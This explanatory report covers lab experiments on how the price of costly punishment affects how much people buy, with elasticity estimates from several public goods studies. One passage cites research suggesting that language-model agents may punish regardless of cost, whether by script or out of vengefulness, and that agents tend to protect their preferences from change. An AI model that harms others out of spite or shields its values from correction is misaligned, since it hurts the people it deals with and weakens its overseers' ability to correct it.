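# How the Price of Punishment Changes the Amount: Demand Curves for Sanctioning in People and AI Agents

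## What is the price of punishment, and what is a demand curve for it?

Costly punishment means giving something up to make another person worse off, usually because that person has behaved badly. For example, a customer might boycott the nearest shop and walk further for bread, or strikers might refuse to speak to a neighbour who went back to work. Economists study this behaviour in the laboratory by letting participants pay from their own earnings to reduce someone else's. The punishment then has a price, which the experimenter can raise or lower. A demand curve for punishment shows how much punishment people buy at each price.

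Most of these experiments use a public goods game, which models a shared project that people can benefit from without contributing. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) added a stage in which players could punish one another, and researchers have used the game ever since. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, 2025) tested 360 versions of it with 7,100 participants. Allowing punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on earnings ranged from a 43 per cent gain to a 44 per cent loss, depending on the version.

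### One round of the game

The numbers here come from Nikiforakis and Normann (2005), in *A Comparative Statics Analysis of Punishment in Public-Good Experiments*. Four players receive 20 units of money each. Each decides, without talking to the others, how many units to put into a shared account and how many to keep. Every unit in the account then pays 0.4 units to each of the four players, whoever put it there:

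earnings = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × total in the shared account

Each contributed unit therefore becomes 1.6 units for the group, but the contributor gets back only 0.4 units and so loses 0.6. If everyone contributes all 20 units, the account holds 80 and each player earns 32. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 20. If three players contribute everything and the fourth, D, contributes nothing, the account holds 60 and pays 24 to each player. The three contributors finish with 24 and D finishes with 44, which is 12 more than D would have earned by contributing everything. A player gains the same 12 units by keeping everything instead of contributing everything, whatever the other three do. A player like D, who contributes less than the others and takes a full share, is called a free rider.

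In the punishment stage that follows, each player sees what each of the others contributed and may buy points against any of them. In one of Nikiforakis and Normann's treatments, a point costs the buyer 1 unit and takes 3 units from the target. Nobody receives the money taken away. The instructions describe this as reducing income and don't use the word "punishment". At the end of the round, players learn how much they lost in total but not who was responsible, so they cannot retaliate against a particular person.

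If one contributor buys four points against D, the contributor drops from 24 to 20 and D drops from 44 to 32, which is what D would have had by contributing. If all three contributors do this, D is left with 8. A player who cared only about money would never buy a point, and if everyone expected that, nobody would fear punishment and nobody would contribute either. But Fehr and Gächter found that, in groups reshuffled every round, players contributed an average of 3.7 units out of 20 without the punishment stage and 11.5 with it.

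### Price, quantity and expenditure

*The demand for punishment* (Carpenter, 2006) defines the *price of punishment* as the amount the punisher pays to take one unit from the target. If the punisher pays 1 unit to remove 3, the price is 1/3. Some researchers call this number the cost-to-impact ratio or the fee-to-fine ratio. Others report its inverse, the number of units removed for each unit spent, which falls as punishment becomes more expensive. Nikiforakis and Normann, for example, describe a punishment "effectiveness" of 3, and Carpenter showed his participants the inverse too. Anyone comparing two studies has to check which ratio each one reports.

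The *quantity of punishment* is the damage, meaning the amount the target loses. *Expenditure* is what the punisher gives up. The three are tied together:

expenditure = price × quantity

The contributor who bought four points against D spent 4 units and did 12 units of damage. Points bought, money spent and damage done are separate measures, though two of them often have the same value. In this example, points bought equal money spent because each point costs 1 unit. Anderson and Putterman's *Do Non-strategic Sanctions Obey the Law of Demand?* describes an experiment in which each unit of punishment always removes one experimental dollar and only its cost varies, so units bought equal damage done.

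The choice of measure can reverse a result. In the first five rounds of Nikiforakis and Normann's experiment, groups facing a price of 1 bought 230 points and groups facing a price of 1/3 bought 163. Counted in points, people bought less punishment when it was cheap. Counted in damage, they bought more than twice as much: 489 units against 230. (The groups with cheap punishment also contributed more and so gave one another less cause to punish, which means that the comparison does not hold the offence fixed.)

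Some designs have no single price. In Fehr and Gächter's original game, each point removed a tenth of the target's first-stage income, but points became more expensive as a player bought more: one point cost 1 unit, two cost 2, three cost 4, and ten cost 30. Against a free rider with 44 units, the first point removed 4.4 units at a price of about 0.23 per unit removed, and the tenth removed another 4.4 at a price of about 1.14. Against a contributor with 24 units, the first point cost about 0.42 per unit removed. Because the price depended on how many points the punisher had already bought and on the target's income, later experimenters who wanted to measure demand mostly gave every point a fixed cost and a fixed effect.

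### Demand curves and elasticity

A *demand curve for punishment* shows how much punishment punishers buy at each price for a given offence. The offence is held fixed because people punish more when the provocation is greater, for instance when the target's contribution falls further below the group's average. A change in price can also change how people behave, as the threat of cheap punishment may deter free riding.

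Economists measure the steepness of the response by the *price elasticity*:

elasticity = percentage change in quantity ÷ percentage change in price

An elasticity of −0.5 means that a 1 per cent rise in price cuts the damage by half a per cent. Demand is inelastic when the elasticity is between 0 and −1, and elastic when it is below −1. The dividing line is −1 because total spending is price times quantity. When the price rises, the punisher spends more in total if the damage falls by a smaller proportion than the price rises, and less if it falls by a larger proportion.

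The table shows some ways the contributor who did 12 units of damage to D at a price of 1/3 might react if the price rose to 1. For a change as large as a tripling, the percentage depends on whether it is measured from the old value or the new one, so the elasticities use logarithms: ln(new quantity ÷ old quantity) ÷ ln(new price ÷ old price).

| Damage at a price of 1 (was 12) | Expenditure (was 4) | Elasticity | Demand |
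|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 0 | flat: the price makes no difference |
| 6 | 6 | −0.63 | inelastic |
| 4 | 4 | −1 | on the dividing line |
| 2 | 2 | −1.63 | elastic |
| 0 | 0 | not defined | the price is above the cut-off |

The *cut-off price* in the last row is the price above which a punisher buys no punishment. Where the rules allow only a yes-or-no choice, the cut-off fully describes an individual's demand, because the person buys the full punishment below that price and none above it. Average demand across many such people can still fall smoothly as the price rises, because their cut-offs differ. A gradual decline in the average is therefore not evidence that any individual cuts back gradually.

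The elasticity of −1 in the table row can arise even when a participant ignores the price. Someone who assigns four points to every free rider out of habit does 12 units of damage when a point removes 3 units and 4 when it removes 1, so the demand curve slopes down. In Anderson and Putterman's design, each unit bought does the same damage at every price, so the same habit would produce a flat line.

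A curve can also fall without any weighing of the price, because players can spend only what they have. Someone holding 24 units can remove at most 24 at a price of 1, and at most 6 at a price of 4, so even a punisher willing to spend everything would do less damage at the higher price. Carpenter, whose prices went as high as 4, checked for this and found that none of his participants had reached the limit of their earnings.

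Two more terms from consumer theory recur in this literature. A good is *ordinary* if people buy less of it as its price rises, as with nearly all goods sold in shops. It is *inferior* if people buy less of it as their income rises, as with long-distance bus tickets when travellers can afford to fly. Carpenter describes punishment as ordinary and inferior. Nikiforakis and Normann write "normal and inferior" and mean the same thing, though in textbooks a normal good is the opposite of an inferior one, because people buy more of it as their income rises.

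The label "inferior" needs some care because the richest players may have the least reason to punish. In the worked round, D is the richest player after the first stage, with 44 units, and has nobody to be angry with. Nikiforakis and Normann similarly explain their own income result by noting that high earners are typically the free riders. When Carpenter controlled for the punisher's and the target's contributions, the effect of income was no longer distinguishable from zero.

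### Why experimenters regroup strangers

If the same four people play together for ten rounds, punishment can be an investment. A contributor who spends 4 units punishing D, and so persuades D to contribute 20 in the next round, gains 0.4 × 20 = 8 units in that round alone. Demand for punishment would then partly be demand for D's future contributions, and it would fall as the price rises for the same reason that demand for any business input does.

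Experimenters remove this motive by changing the groups after every round. In the "stranger" version of Fehr and Gächter's experiment, a computer randomly sorted 24 people into new groups of four each round. A player had a 3 in 23 chance of being grouped with any particular person again in the next round, and couldn't recognise them if that happened. A stricter version, "perfect stranger" matching, guarantees that no two people meet twice. Anderson and Putterman used it with 18 people, who played five rounds in groups of three.

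Anderson and Putterman point out one remaining possibility, that a punisher might want to reform a free rider for the benefit of whoever meets that person later. But nobody meets the free rider after the final round, and punishment in that round did not differ detectably from punishment in earlier rounds.

Carpenter also let each participant see and punish only one other member of the group, which kept participants from basing their decisions on what other punishers might do. When three people can punish the same member, each may leave it to the others, or hold back for fear that the combined penalty will be far too large, as when D lost 36 units for a gain of 12.

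### Anger or a taste

Anderson and Putterman compare two explanations of why people pay to punish when it can bring them no future gain. In one, cheated players are so angry that they hit back without weighing the consequences. Fehr and Gächter give an example from the American fuel shortage of 1979, when drivers queued for hours at petrol stations and somebody shot a motorist dead for pushing in. It is hard to believe that the killer weighed the consequences first. If punishment is always like that, economists must take account of it as a fact about people but cannot analyse it as a purchase.

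On the rival account, hurting a free rider gives satisfaction as jam or ice cream does, in Anderson and Putterman's comparison. The taste need not be rational in itself, but the person who has it can still ask whether the satisfaction from another unit of damage is worth the money. Their demand curve will fall as long as each further unit brings less satisfaction than the last. Suppose that the first unit taken from D is worth 1.25 units of money to the punisher, the second 1.15, the third 1.05, and so on in steps of 0.10. At a price of 0.30 this person removes ten units, because the tenth is still worth 0.35 but the eleventh is worth only 0.25. At a price of 1 they remove three. Above 1.25 they remove none, so 1.25 is their cut-off price.

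Both accounts allow for more punishment when the offence is worse, since a worse offence can provoke more anger and make revenge more satisfying. They differ on whether price matters. If anger overrides any concern about price, the amount of punishment depends only on the offence, and the demand curve stays flat as the price rises, for as long as the punisher can pay. Anderson and Putterman varied the price to test this, and their participants bought less punishment as it rose.

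The same question arises for an AI agent, which here means a language model that receives the rules of such a game as text and replies with its choices. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) found in *Outraged AI* that the models they tested gave cost less weight than people did. Indifference to price suggests rage in a person, but in a language model it has at least two quite different explanations.

One possibility is that the model follows a script learned in training, so that the description of an unfair act triggers punishment regardless of the cost. Some independent evidence supports the idea that models play games this way. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran models of the Qwen 2.5 family through a repeated public goods game and concluded that they retrieve a way of playing that suits the general type of game. Their contributions stayed flat or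 rose where people's decline, and they did not turn selfish in the last round even when told in the prompt that it was the last. Teo's evidence concerns contributions, though, and a model could contribute out of habit and still consider the price of punishing.

The other explanation for a flat demand curve is extreme vengefulness. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton call an agent vengeful if it values harming those it believes have wronged it or broken some norm for its own sake, rather than as a means to something else. A mildly vengeful agent can have a low cut-off price. An extremely vengeful agent values every further unit of harm more than any price it is able to pay, so its demand curve is as flat as that of an agent following a script. Whether the agent is vengeful or following a script matters in practice because, as Macé and colleagues argue,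 agents tend to protect their preferences from change, which makes those preferences likely to outlast other features of their behaviour. A flat curve could also come from an agent that would have cared about the price but did not register it.

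## Do people buy less punishment when its price is varied from round to round?

Yes, on average. Anderson and Putterman ran one experiment to estimate a demand curve for punishment, and Carpenter ran another. In both, participants did less damage to one another as the price rose, but the estimates of how strongly they responded differ. Anderson and Putterman's averages imply an elasticity of about −0.5, while Carpenter estimated −1.22, or −0.79 after controlling for how badly the target had behaved and some other differences.

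In both experiments, each person faced several prices in turn. Anderson and Putterman gave each player a private price that changed at random, whereas Carpenter announced prices in advance and charged everyone in the room the same one. The private price gives a cleaner estimate, as the next few paragraphs explain.

### A private price drawn at random

Anderson and Putterman recruited 216 people at the University of Rhode Island and Brown University to play a public goods game in groups of three. Each player received 10 experimental dollars a round, each worth 25 US cents. Every experimental dollar put into the shared account paid 0.60 experimental dollars to each group member.

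After the contributions, each player saw what the other two had given and their own price of punishment for that round. They then entered how many whole dollars, if any, to remove from each of the other two. Nobody could remove more than the target had earned, or spend more than they had earned themselves, in the first stage. Everyone then joined a new group of strangers for the next of the five rounds.

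Each session used one of three sets of prices:

- 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30
- 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70
- 0, 0.30, 0.60, 0.90 and 1.20

Each participant faced all five prices, one per round, in a separate random order. They knew the five possible prices but not which one anyone else had in that round.

The secrecy solves a problem with most attempts to estimate demand, which is that other factors change along with the price. Hot weather, for example, raises both the price of ice cream and the amount sold, so a plot of sales against price does not show how buyers react to price alone. In a punishment experiment, the amount of free riding can change with the price, because cheap punishment can deter it. If a whole group knows that punishment costs 0.05, people might buy little of it simply because everyone has behaved well.

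Because prices are random and private, players deciding how much to contribute don't know what it would cost the others to punish them. Someone who draws 0.05 and someone who draws 0.30 from the same set will therefore see equally bad behaviour on average, so any systematic difference in how much they punish comes from the price. The random order also keeps the price from trending up or down as players gain experience. Each person chooses at five prices, so the comparison does not depend on which people happened to draw a low one.

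Anderson and Putterman's paper is inconsistent about when players learned their price. According to the description of the design, they learned it after contributing, but according to a line in the instructions, they learned it at the start of the round. If players knew their price from the start, it could have affected their own contributions but not those of the other two players, so the offence still did not depend on the punisher's price.

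### How much people took at each price

Each participant made two punishment decisions a round, one for each of the other group members, for a total of 2,160 decisions. Participants punished in 161 of 288 decisions (56 per cent) when punishment was free, and in 510 of 1,872 (27 per cent) when it had a cost.

The table gives the average damage per target at some of the prices, counting the many decisions not to punish as zero. The figures come from the 2003 working paper on the study, which Anderson and Putterman published in *Games and Economic Behavior* in 2006.

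| Price | Average damage per target | Average expenditure per target |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | over 3 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 1.62 | 0.16 |
| 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| 1.20 | 0.38 | 0.46 |

The decline also appears within each set of prices. In the two sets that start at zero, average damage fell at every step. In the set from 0.30 to 0.70, it generally fell, but not between 0.50 and 0.60. Some people still punished at a price of 1.20, when removing a dollar from the target cost them more than a dollar.

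The decline counts against the idea that players punish by habit, which in this design would have produced a flat line.

### Separating the price from the offence

The averages in the table mix trivial offences with serious ones. To separate the effect of price from that of the target's contribution, Anderson and Putterman estimated both together. Ordinary regression, which fits a straight line, suits these data poorly because more than two-thirds of the decisions were zeros. A zero may come from someone who nearly punished or from someone who would never have considered it. A straight line can also predict negative amounts of punishment, which the game did not allow.

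They used a tobit model instead, which is a regression for quantities that cannot fall below some limit. It assumes that each player has an underlying inclination to punish, which can be negative, and that the player buys punishment only when the inclination is above zero. At positive prices, the main part of their estimate is:

inclination = constant + 0.532 × shortfall − 0.027 × price in cents

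damage = inclination if it is above zero, and otherwise 0

The shortfall is how many dollars less the target contributed than the average of the other two group members. The full model also allows for chance and for some people punishing more than others in general. The effects of the shortfall and the price are both much larger than their standard errors (0.059 and 0.005, respectively). The ratio of the two effects implies that a price rise of about 20 cents cancels out the effect of one more dollar of shortfall. How far a target contributed above the average made no detectable difference to punishment.

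In the model, when a target has contributed two dollars less than the others, raising the price from 0.40 to 0.90 halves the expected damage from 0.40 dollars to 0.20, an elasticity of about −0.85. When the shortfall is 5.20 dollars, the expected damage halves from one dollar to half a dollar as the price rises from 0.05 to 0.60. Because that is a twelvefold increase in price, the elasticity is only about −0.28. Demand is inelastic in both cases, but much less so at the higher prices. This is partly built into the model, where every extra cent has the same effect on the inclination to punish. Doubling a price of 0.60 therefore reduces that inclination more than doubling a price of 0.05, because it adds 60 cents rather than 5.

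### When punishment is free

Setting the price at zero tests whether people punish for reasons other than money. A player who cares only about money has no reason to punish for free and no reason to hold back. Everyone had to type in a number, so entering zero took as much effort as entering five. Anderson and Putterman reasoned that if players had no feelings about punishing, their choices would be scattered randomly over the whole range.

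Players took far more from others when punishment was free, but they still took the most from the worst free riders. Based on the free decisions alone, a target who contributed two dollars less than the others would lose an estimated 3.26 dollars to each punisher on average, and one who contributed four dollars less would lose 4.58. At a price of 0.30, the model for all prices puts these losses at 0.43 and 0.73 dollars.

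Players also chose their targets almost as carefully when punishment was free as when they had to pay for it. Some punishment in these games hits generous contributors. When players paid to punish, the target was the group's highest contributor, or tied for highest, in 23 per cent of cases. Anderson and Putterman's totals imply a figure of about 24 per cent when punishment was free.

Players also limited their punishment when it was free. At a price of zero, they took just over three dollars on average, but this includes the 44 per cent of decisions in which they took nothing. When they did take something, they took between five and six dollars on average, or somewhat more. Players typically held about 15 dollars at that stage. Most people seem to have wanted to do only a certain amount of damage, although some may have held back because they expected the third group member to punish as well.

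### Total spending goes up

Between prices of 0.05 and 1.20, average damage fell from 1.95 to 0.38, but expenditure per target rose from about 0.10 to 0.46. People bought less punishment and paid more for it in total, which means that demand was inelastic. The elasticity over the whole range is:

ln(0.38 ÷ 1.95) ÷ ln(1.20 ÷ 0.05) = −1.64 ÷ 3.18 ≈ −0.51

A weakness of this figure is that it compares different people, since only those with the cheapest set of prices faced 0.05 and only those with the widest set faced 1.20. The two groups also had different ideas of what a normal price was, which could have affected how much they bought. Anderson and Putterman noticed that people with the 0.30 to 0.70 set bought less than others did at comparable prices. However, a statistical test did not detect a difference between that set and the widest one at the two prices they shared, 0.30 and 0.60.

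The averages for each set make it possible to check the result without mixing them:

| Set of prices | Average contribution (out of 10) | Damage per target | Expenditure per target | Earnings before punishment | Earnings after punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.30 | 6.76 | 1.88 | 0.14 | 15.41 | 11.36 |
| 0.30 to 0.70 | 6.34 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 15.07 | 13.97 |
| 0 to 1.20 | 6.31 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 15.06 | 12.44 |

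In the cheapest set, players spent an average of 0.14 at each of five prices, or 0.70 in total. They spent nothing at a price of zero, about 0.10 at 0.05 and 0.16 at 0.10, which leaves 0.44 for the top two prices, or about 0.22 at each. In the widest set they spent 1.60 in total, including 0.46 at a price of 1.20. They spent the remaining 1.14 at prices of 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90, an average of 0.38 at each. Spending was therefore highest at the top of each set, and demand was inelastic within both. The elasticity was roughly −0.5 in the cheapest set and −0.7 in the widest. The simple figure of −0.51 is about right for low prices but probably understates the response to high ones.

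The table also shows that groups with the lowest set of prices contributed slightly more than the others and earned slightly more before punishment, but finished with the least because they deducted so much from one another's earnings. Groups with no price below 0.30 finished with the most.

### Prices of up to 4

Carpenter studied a higher range of prices. His 72 participants, all undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont, played 15 rounds in groups of four that changed every round. Each player began a round with 25 units of money, and each unit put into the shared account paid 0.5 units to every member. The price of punishment was 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 for three rounds each, rising in three of the six sessions and falling in the other three.

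Each player could punish only one other group member, and entered how much to spend rather than how much damage to do. A player who ignored the price and always spent the same amount would therefore have an elasticity of −1.

Average spending on punishment fell during the rising-price sessions and grew during the falling-price sessions. In the last three rounds of the rising-price sessions, when it cost 4 units to remove 1, nobody bought any punishment.

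Carpenter also fitted a tobit model, since players took nothing in 845 of the 1,080 decisions. With only the price and the punisher's income in the model, the elasticity was −1.22. He then added the punisher's sex, whether the price was rising or falling, how much the other group members had contributed in the previous round, and how far the target's and the punisher's contributions differed from the group average. The elasticity became −0.79, so some of the apparent response to price was a response to how people had behaved.

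The second figure can be reconstructed from his results. The average price was 1.55 and the average damage about 1.84 units. At those averages, the model with controls implies that damage falls by about 0.94 units for each one-unit rise in price. A 1 per cent rise in price is 0.0155 units, which lowers damage by about 0.0145 units, or 0.79 per cent of the average.

The calculation applies to the middle of the price range and is unreliable at the top. Carpenter fitted a curve with a squared term, which allowed demand to flatten out as the price rose. The fitted curve is lowest at a price of about 3 and then rises, but in the rising-price sessions punishment had disappeared by a price of 4.

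His two estimates also fall on opposite sides of −1, the line between elastic and inelastic demand. Carpenter concludes that demand is inelastic, and the estimate with controls is better because it comes closer to holding the offence fixed. But he gives no margin of error for either elasticity, and the standard error on the main price term is about a quarter of its size, so the difference between −0.79 and −1 is weak evidence that demand is inelastic.

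Income made little difference to punishment. A 1 per cent rise in income reduced it by 0.27 per cent in the simple model and by 0.09 per cent with the controls. People might also cut back at high prices because punishing has made them poorer, since those who punished spent an average of 14 per cent of that round's income on it. Carpenter separated this effect from the direct effect of the price and found that the direct effect accounted for more than 99 per cent of the response. Anderson and Putterman found no effect of earnings, but they would not have expected one because punishment in their experiment was so cheap relative to earnings.

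Carpenter found no detectable effect of punishment on how much the punished players contributed afterwards. Participants kept buying punishment anyway, which suggests that they were not doing it only to make others contribute more.

### Did announcing the prices distort the result?

Carpenter told players the full sequence of prices at the start. He acknowledges this could have distorted the estimates. Players who knew that punishment was about to become expensive might have bought more of it early, and those who knew it would become cheap might have waited. In both cases, the demand curve would look steeper than it really is.

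He replies that the model with controls accounts for the order of prices. One term measures whether players in the rising-price sessions punished more or less overall, and another measures whether they responded more or less strongly to price. Neither was statistically significant, but the second estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large difference between the two orders. Damage fell by an estimated 0.32 units more per unit of price in the rising-price sessions, with a standard error of 0.33. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall about 0.97 units larger than in the other sessions to one 0.33 units smaller, while the price effect itself is only 0.94 units at the average price.

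The way he matched players is more reassuring. With about 12 people in a session, a player had only about a 1 in 11 chance of being able to punish the same person in the next round. An angry player who waited for a lower price would usually have lost the opportunity to punish that free rider.

Anderson and Putterman also object that players who all know the current price may change their contributions in response. Carpenter's participants did. Average contributions over the whole experiment were almost identical in the two price orders, at 7.55 and 7.59 units out of 25. But contributions fell steadily in the rising-price sessions, while in the falling-price sessions they dropped at first and then recovered as punishment became cheaper.

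Carpenter's controls only partly deal with this, because they compare the target's contribution with the group average. When everybody contributes very little, nobody falls far below the average, and players may also feel they have less right to complain. Punishment stopped entirely at a price of 4, but this happened in the final three rounds, after contributions had been falling throughout the session, so the high price is only one possible cause.

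When an experiment reshuffles the same people, one player's decisions can influence others, who then influence someone else, so decisions within a session are not fully independent. Carpenter tested for this by allowing each session to have its own general level of punishment. In a simpler model without the cut-off at zero, this hardly changed the price term, which was −4.44 in one version and −4.46 in the other.

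Anderson and Putterman's experiment is the stronger evidence on the slope of the curve, because it had three times as many participants as Carpenter's and used private, random prices. Carpenter's has the advantage of going well above a price of 1. The two sets of results are also more compatible than the headline elasticities suggest. Anderson and Putterman's participants became more responsive as the price rose, with an elasticity of roughly −0.5 in the low-price set and −0.7 in the wide one, and Carpenter's −0.79 applies at a price of 1.55, higher than any price Anderson and Putterman used.

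### Later evidence

*Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* (Weber, Weisel and Gächter, 2018) also used a private random price, but each person faced only one. Its 272 participants played a single round in groups of four. After contributing, each player drew a price of 1/3 or 1 with equal probability and could buy up to five points against each of the other group members. Each point cost 1 unit and removed 3 units at the lower price or 1 unit at the higher price.

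To find out whether people who refuse to cooperate also refuse to punish, the researchers sorted participants by how they had played an earlier game. Conditional cooperators contributed more when others did, and dispositional free riders contributed nothing regardless of what others gave. The table shows how much each type spent on average to punish people who had contributed less than the punisher, and how much damage that spending did.

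| Type of participant | Expenditure at a price of 1/3 | Expenditure at a price of 1 | Damage at a price of 1/3 | Damage at a price of 1 | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 1.19 | 0.56 | 3.57 | 0.56 | −1.7 |
| Dispositional free riders | 1.19 | 0.68 | 3.57 | 0.68 | −1.5 |

Cooperators and free riders both spent significantly less on punishment at the higher price. The share who punished at all also fell, from 60 to 29 per cent among cooperators and from 71 to 39 per cent among free riders. Nobody had played at another price before, so the drop cannot come from noticing a price rise between rounds. But participants knew that both prices were possible, so those who drew the higher one knew they had been unlucky.

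Demand here was elastic, unlike in Anderson and Putterman's experiment, perhaps partly because of how players bought punishment. Each point removed three units from a target at the low price and one at the high price, so someone who bought the same number of points at both prices would already have an elasticity of −1. The limit of five points also meant that a player could remove 15 units from a target at the low price but only 5 at the high price, which would exaggerate the response of anyone who wanted to remove more than 5 at the high price.

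The higher price also removed one reason for punishing, which was to catch up with the free rider. A player who spends 1 unit at a price of 1/3 narrows the gap by 2 units, but at a price of 1 both players lose the same amount and the gap stays the same. Some people may have punished at the lower price only to catch up, and they would have had no reason to punish at the higher one even if they did not mind the expense. Weber and colleagues chose the two prices because of this difference, so their elasticities combine the effect of cost with the effect of losing that motive.

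Participants also reported how angry they felt about each group member's contribution. Their anger rose as the other person's contribution fell further below their own, and it rose similarly at both prices. Angrier people also punished more. The people who drew the higher price therefore seem to have been provoked in much the same way as the others, yet they spent about half as much on punishment. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that anger makes people ignore the price, at least for the level of anger that a laboratory game can produce.

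The largest recent collection of punishment decisions comes from Alsobay, whose participants punished one another 15,471 times. Each coin spent on punishment did between 1 and 4 coins of damage, so the price of removing one coin ranged from 1 to 0.25. The main analysis examines how well groups do when punishment is available and does not estimate a demand curve. In a statistical model trained to predict the groups' earnings, damage per coin was the least important feature of the game. Scrambling it barely changed the model's accuracy, whereas scrambling whether players could talk to each other raised the error by 60 per cent.

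Individual players may still have responded to the price. Cheap punishment can raise contributions, which increases a group's earnings, but it can also lead players to destroy more of those earnings, as it did in Anderson and Putterman's cheapest set. Alsobay also gave everyone in a group the same price for the whole game, so players had time to adjust their contributions to it.

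## What happens when a whole group faces the same price throughout?

When everyone in a group faces the same known price, lowering it has two opposing effects on the amount of punishment. People are willing to do more damage for a given offence, but there are fewer offences to punish because cheap punishment deters free riding. In one experiment, the groups with the cheapest punishment did less damage than groups where it cost a third more.

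Giving each group one price is a sensible way to test how a rule affects a group, since people outside the laboratory often know roughly what punishing costs and behave accordingly. But the resulting damage figures form a demand curve only after they are corrected for how badly people behaved.

### An early experiment on shared resources

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, studied common-pool resources such as fisheries, forests and groundwater basins, where whatever one person takes is no longer there for the others. The offence is taking too much. In some of their experiments, players could repeatedly pay a fee to fine another player. The price, meaning the fee divided by the fine, was either 1/2 or 1/4.

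Players punished less often when it cost more. This is an early sign that price matters, but Nikiforakis and Normann note that the paper gives few details. The result also covers only how often people punished, not how much damage they did.

### Four prices in the public goods game

Nikiforakis and Normann (2008) ran a more systematic test. They put 120 people into 30 groups of four, which stayed together for ten rounds of the game described at the start of this report. Six groups played without punishment. In the others, a punishment point always cost the punisher 1 unit and took 1, 2, 3 or 4 units from the target, with six groups at each level. The players' identifying numbers changed every round, so nobody could track a free rider between rounds.

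| Price | Average contribution (out of 20) | Contributed nothing in the last two rounds | Contributed everything in the last two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 4.69 | 79% | 2% |
| 1 | 8.05 | 40% | 15% |
| 1/2 | 11.83 | 23% | 35% |
| 1/3 | 15.87 | 2% | 52% |
| 1/4 | 17.03 | 6% | 75% |

The lower the price of punishment, the more players contributed on average. In the first round, though, average contributions ranged from 40 to 63 per cent of players' money, with no detectable difference between the versions. After that, contributions fell in the groups with no punishment or a price of 1, stayed roughly level at a price of 1/2, and rose at the two lowest prices. Seeing how other players behaved at a given price seems to have affected contributions more than knowing the price in advance.

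The size of the penalties helps to explain why. A player who holds back one more unit gains 0.6 units. Nikiforakis and Normann estimated that each of the other three players took an extra 0.37 units from a player for every unit that player contributed below the others' average. The three together therefore took 1.11 units, almost twice the gain. This estimate pools all four prices, though, so it does not show at which price free riding becomes profitable.

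The effect on earnings varied between experiments. Nikiforakis and Normann found clear gains over the game without punishment only at prices of 1/3 and 1/4. Egas and Riedl (2008), in *The economics of altruistic punishment and the maintenance of cooperation*, found that earnings were lowest when punishment kept cooperation going.

### A demand curve that slopes the wrong way

The next table shows how much players punished one another in the first five rounds. The last two columns are calculated from Nikiforakis and Normann's averages, and the figures for the lowest price are approximate.

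| Price | Points bought | Damage | Held back per player per round | Damage per unit held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 230 | 230 | 10.4 | 0.18 |
| 1/2 | 193 | 386 | 7.7 | 0.42 |
| 1/3 | 163 | 489 | 5.6 | 0.72 |
| 1/4 | 70 | 280 | about 4 | about 0.6 |

The midpoint formula gives an elasticity for each step by measuring every change against the average of the old and new values. Between prices of 1 and 1/2, the elasticity of damage is −0.76, and between 1/2 and 1/3 it is −0.59. Between 1/3 and 1/4, the price falls by 29 per cent and the damage falls by 54 per cent:

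elasticity = −54% ÷ −29% ≈ +1.90

(The logarithmic formula used earlier gives almost the same results.)

The elasticity is probably positive because players in the cheapest groups had less to punish, not because people want less punishment when it is cheaper. By then, most players in those groups were contributing most of their money. Dividing the damage by the amount that players held back reduces the drop between the two lowest prices from 43 per cent to about 17 per cent.

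Nikiforakis and Normann made a more careful correction by running a regression on individual punishment decisions that controlled for the target's contribution relative to the others, the group's average contribution, the punisher's income and the round. Over all ten rounds, average damage per decision was 0.28 units lower at a price of 1/4 than at 1/3. In the regression, the difference is only 0.13. The correction makes demand steeper at higher prices. Damage was 0.43 units higher at a price of 1/3 than at 1 before the correction, and 0.64 units higher after it.

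The regression therefore removes about half of the wrong slope. Some of the rest may come from the fitted curve, which includes a squared term and so must eventually turn down if its rise is slowing. Some may also be chance, because the damage members did to one another varied widely between groups. Calculated from contributions and earnings over ten rounds, it ranged from 12 to 177 units in the six groups with a price of 1/3 and from 24 to 120 in the six with a price of 1/4. The averages are 101 and 68. The difference of 33 has a standard error of about 29, so it could easily be due to which people were grouped together.

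The groups with a price of 1 have a different problem. Three of them contributed only 2 to 4 units per player on average and did a combined 34 units of damage over the whole experiment. The other three contributed 9 to 16 units per player and did 266 units of damage. As in Carpenter's rising-price sessions, few people have grounds to complain where almost everyone free rides. Punishment may have kept contributions up in the more generous groups, or generous players may have been more willing to punish. Either way, a shortage of aggrieved contributors partly explains the low total at a price of 1. The number of units held back is a poor measure of provocation in the low-contributing groups, because players who contribute nothing may not offend others who do the same.

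Punishing someone in the final round cannot improve their future contributions, which removes one complication. Contributions dropped in that round, and more players punished at each lower price: 2 of the 24 at a price of 1, 3 at 1/2, 5 at 1/3 and 9 at 1/4. These numbers are small, and the offences were not identical across prices.

Nikiforakis and Normann conclude that punishment is an ordinary good, which they call "normal." Their regression supports this over most of the price range, but their raw totals support it only down to a price of 1/3.

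They also compare their results with a model by Fehr and Schmidt in which people dislike unequal earnings. Suppose a contributor spends 1 unit to take 2 from a free rider. The gap between them narrows by 1 unit, but the punisher falls 1 unit behind each of the other two contributors, so the punisher faces more inequality overall. The model therefore predicts no punishment at prices of 1 and 1/2. Yet players bought 556 points at those prices over ten rounds, compared with 304 at the two lower prices. Many of them must have punished for some reason other than evening out earnings.

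### Buying the same number of points at every price

Nikiforakis and Normann always charged 1 unit for a punishment point and changed the price of punishment by changing how much damage a point did. An agent that buys four points against every free rider out of habit, like the one in the first section, therefore does twice the damage when the price halves, so its elasticity is exactly −1.

By contrast, an agent that wants to remove 12 units from every free rider buys 12, 6, 4 and 3 points at the four prices. The damage never changes, so the elasticity is zero, but the agent has to notice how much each point removes to buy the right number. In this design, then, an agent must attend to one part of the price to produce a flat curve, which it would not need to do to produce an elasticity of −1.

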